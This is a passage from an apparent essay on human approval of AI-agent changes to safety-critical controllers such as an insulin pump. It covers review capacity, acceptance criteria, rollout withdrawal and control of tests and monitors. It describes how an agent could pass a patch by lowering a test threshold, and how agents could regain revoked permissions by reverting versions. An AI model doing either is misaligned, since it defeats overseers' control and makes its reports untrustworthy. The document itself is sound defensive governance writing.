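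A reviewer who catches 39 per cent of hidden defects is also better than no reviewer, provided that others don't check less as a result. Someone accountable for a change has a reason to demand evidence and to refuse the change without it. This benefit disappears if the company treats refusal as obstruction.

The objection is therefore a good reason to reject a rule that people must sign every change however fast the changes come, but not to reject human approval at a rate people can manage. The manager who sets that rate should be accountable for whether reviewers have enough time, and a reviewer should be able to stop a change solely because they have not had time to understand it.

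The company must also define what the reviewer does. Zietsman distinguishes between having a check and having an adequate one, and gives "review outputs before accepting them" as an example of an inadequate instruction. An adequate instruction specifies what the reviewer examines, the criteria, and what happens if the output fails. For the patch, it might tell the verifier to measure how much of a five-cycle vibration passes through the filter and to reject anything above a fixed percentage.

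### Fewer decisions, with more time for each

Many engineers would prefer to make fewer, more important decisions. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, but eleven wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones.

A release is a natural point for human approval because the release manager can consider how several changes work together, which a reviewer of one change cannot do. But the manager has no time to reread all the code, and so needs a complete list of changes and any objections to them. The release decision therefore adds to the reviews of individual changes and cannot replace them.

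Having people set acceptance criteria saves more of their time. The 100 hours of weekly reading in the earlier example allow two hours for each proposal. If the company spent those hours on ten acceptance criteria, each would get ten hours, and the work would not have to be repeated the following week. People could also set the criteria before seeing any results, when nobody has a finished product to defend.

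But people may misunderstand a criterion just as they misunderstand code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are short statements of conditions a program's output must satisfy. The programmers recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions as correct but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

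In one of the paper's examples, a program checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given distance, but the assertion compares only numbers with different values. If the list contains only two 3s, the program correctly reports a close pair, and the assertion treats this answer as an error. Written explanations did not improve the programmers' judgement overall. Their judgement was less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, and they were more confident with poor explanations than with none.

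An approver should therefore see how a criterion handles examples that should pass and examples that should fail. For the insulin pump, engineers could plant errors in the filter, as they do to judge a test suite, and show the approver which ones the proposed criteria catch.

People should also approve specifications and safety limits, because these involve a choice about acceptable harm. For an insulin pump, setting a dose limit means deciding how much high glucose to tolerate to avoid low glucose. That limit then applies to every future version of the controller, including versions that no person will read. The maker still has to approve the release of a new filter, because a good dose limit does not show whether the filter will trigger false alarms.

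### Withdrawal after deployment

Before releasing a version, a company should decide what would make it withdraw that version. The 40,000 pump wearers in the earlier example would normally report about 83 cases of severe low glucose a week. A limit of 110 cases a week would raise a false alarm only about once in ten years. If an update increased the true rate by half, the limit would detect the increase in the first full week about nine times in ten, provided wearers reported promptly. Without a limit, managers will be tempted to wait another week for clearer figures.

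Stopping a rollout should be easier than starting one. A release may need several signatures, but any one signer should be able to pause it, because a needless pause usually does less harm than a continuing hazard. Software can also pause the rollout automatically when reports pass the limit.

Removing a version from machines already in use is harder because the earlier version may have problems of its own. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes that restoring old software should always require fresh authorisation, even if the code is identical to a previously approved version. The rule is meant to stop AI agents from recovering spent budgets or revoked permissions by returning to an earlier version. It also makes sense for controllers, because the old filter may not suit a sensor the maker has since introduced.

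Waiting for a new approval in an emergency could be dangerous, so the maker should approve a fallback together with each release and check it again whenever the sensors or other hardware change. The maker should also record which later versions and other products reuse the code. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that removing the original source of a fault can leave the fault in everything derived from that source.

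### Who may change the tests and the monitor

All five decisions rely on tests or safety limits, so an agent that can change those can get around the decisions. The twelve-line patch would fail the stray-reading test in the insulin pump's model plan, because the simulated wearer's glucose falls to 60 milligrams per decilitre and the minimum is 70. If the agent changes the minimum in the test to 60, the patch passes, and a report that it met every criterion will be true.

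Gong and colleagues propose that approval of changes to evaluators or update procedures remain with an authority that the proposed change cannot modify or replace. Evaluators include tests, scoring programs and anything else used to decide which version goes forward. An agent may still suggest a better test, but its account should not have permission to install it. The same rule should apply to run-time monitors, approval records and the software that distributes updates.

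Several approvals are not enough if one party controls them all. Zhu and Wang count approvals as independent only if they come from sources that the software under review doesn't control, whatever those sources are called. Their prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test scenarios, each run in two ways. The prototype can enforce who may approve something, but it cannot determine whether the approver's reasons are good.

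Tan asks who checks a checker that a system has rewritten. A second checker could, but it would need checking too. The chain has to end with people who can understand the final check, and Tan concludes that this limits how complicated a redesign can safely be. A company that can no longer explain its acceptance tests to an independent assessor should simplify them before letting an agent rewrite them.

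Engineers can see what a new test changes by running both the old and new tests on saved versions of the controller. Gong and colleagues recommend this method for distinguishing changes in the evaluator from changes in the system. If a version fails the old test but passes the new one, whoever proposed the new test should explain why the old verdict was wrong. The company should also approve the new test before it considers any patch that would benefit from it.

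### Four cases

| Case | Who can refuse | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve-line patch | The independent verifier, the safety engineer and the release manager, plus the regulator where the law requires authorisation | The changed requirement, a list of everything that uses the filtered signal, and results from tests designed for the quicker filter |
| An urgent security fix | The release manager and a safety engineer on call | Evidence of the threat, the exact change, results from a short set of tests chosen in advance, and a plan for a limited rollout |
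| A change to the monitor or the acceptance tests | The owner of the safety limits, who works outside the project, plus the regulator if it authorised those limits or tests | Past versions that would now get a different verdict, and a reason that does not depend on any waiting patch |
| Adaptation on one patient's device | The maker and the regulator for the adaptation rule, and the wearer or clinician for its use | For the rule, its bounds and the trial results; for its use, how doses have changed and how to turn adaptation off |

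The twelve-line patch needs a decision on the change itself because it alters a safety function and its effect depends on the machine. A reviewer can read twelve lines in about five minutes, but will learn in that time only that the code does what the agent described. The engineer who adopts the patch should first write a version from the requirement without looking at the agent's code. This takes little time because the patch is short, and it makes the agent's code more familiar. Any difference between the two versions also gives the verifier something specific to investigate.

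It is harder to decide when to release an urgent security fix, because delay can also injure people. Suppose attackers can send false commands to 40,000 pumps and would harm one wearer in 10,000 each week, or four people. The fix is ready, but without another week of testing it has a 2 per cent chance of containing a defect that would harm one wearer in 100. The expected harm from releasing it at once is 0.02 × 400, or eight people, so the maker should wait. If attacks became three times as common, waiting would harm twelve people and the maker should release the fix immediately. These estimates will be rough, but people who make them have to compare both risks instead of assuming that an urgent fix is safer.

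The maker may have better choices than waiting or updating every pump. It could switch off the vulnerable wireless function if the pump works safely without it, or send the fix to 400 wearers first. The security team can recommend a release, but a safety engineer must be able to refuse it, since Volvo's camera repair showed that a fix for one problem can disable something more important. The package should contain only the security fix. The release manager should also set a deadline for the remaining tests and decide again on that date whether to keep the fix in use.

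A change to a monitor can look like an improvement while making the system less safe. If a team moves the shuttle's braking boundary closer to the wall, the backup will take over less often and passengers will have a smoother ride. Fewer interventions could mean that the inner controller has improved, or only that the monitor now allows more danger. The owner of the limits should therefore ask for the stopping distance to be recalculated for the worst brakes and wettest road the shuttle may encounter. That person's pay and promotion should not depend on how smoothly the shuttle runs.

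When a controller adapts on one patient's device, nobody can approve every adjustment, and the wearer's record provides little evidence about rare harm. At the rate in the iLet trial's comparison group, a person would have an episode of severe low glucose about once every nine years. If adaptation doubled that risk, neither the wearer nor a doctor could detect the change from a few months of data. They could notice signs that occur more often, such as increased time below 70 mg/dL, but the maker has to look for the rarer harm in data from all wearers.

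The wearer should still be able to refuse adaptation, as iLet wearers can by choosing the original dosing behaviour. The maker remains responsible for the algorithm even if the wearer accepts adaptation. The pump should also not offer to restore old settings without a check. If a wearer has lost 20 kilograms since the pump learned those settings, returning to them could cause an overdose, so the pump should prompt for the current weight and start learning again.
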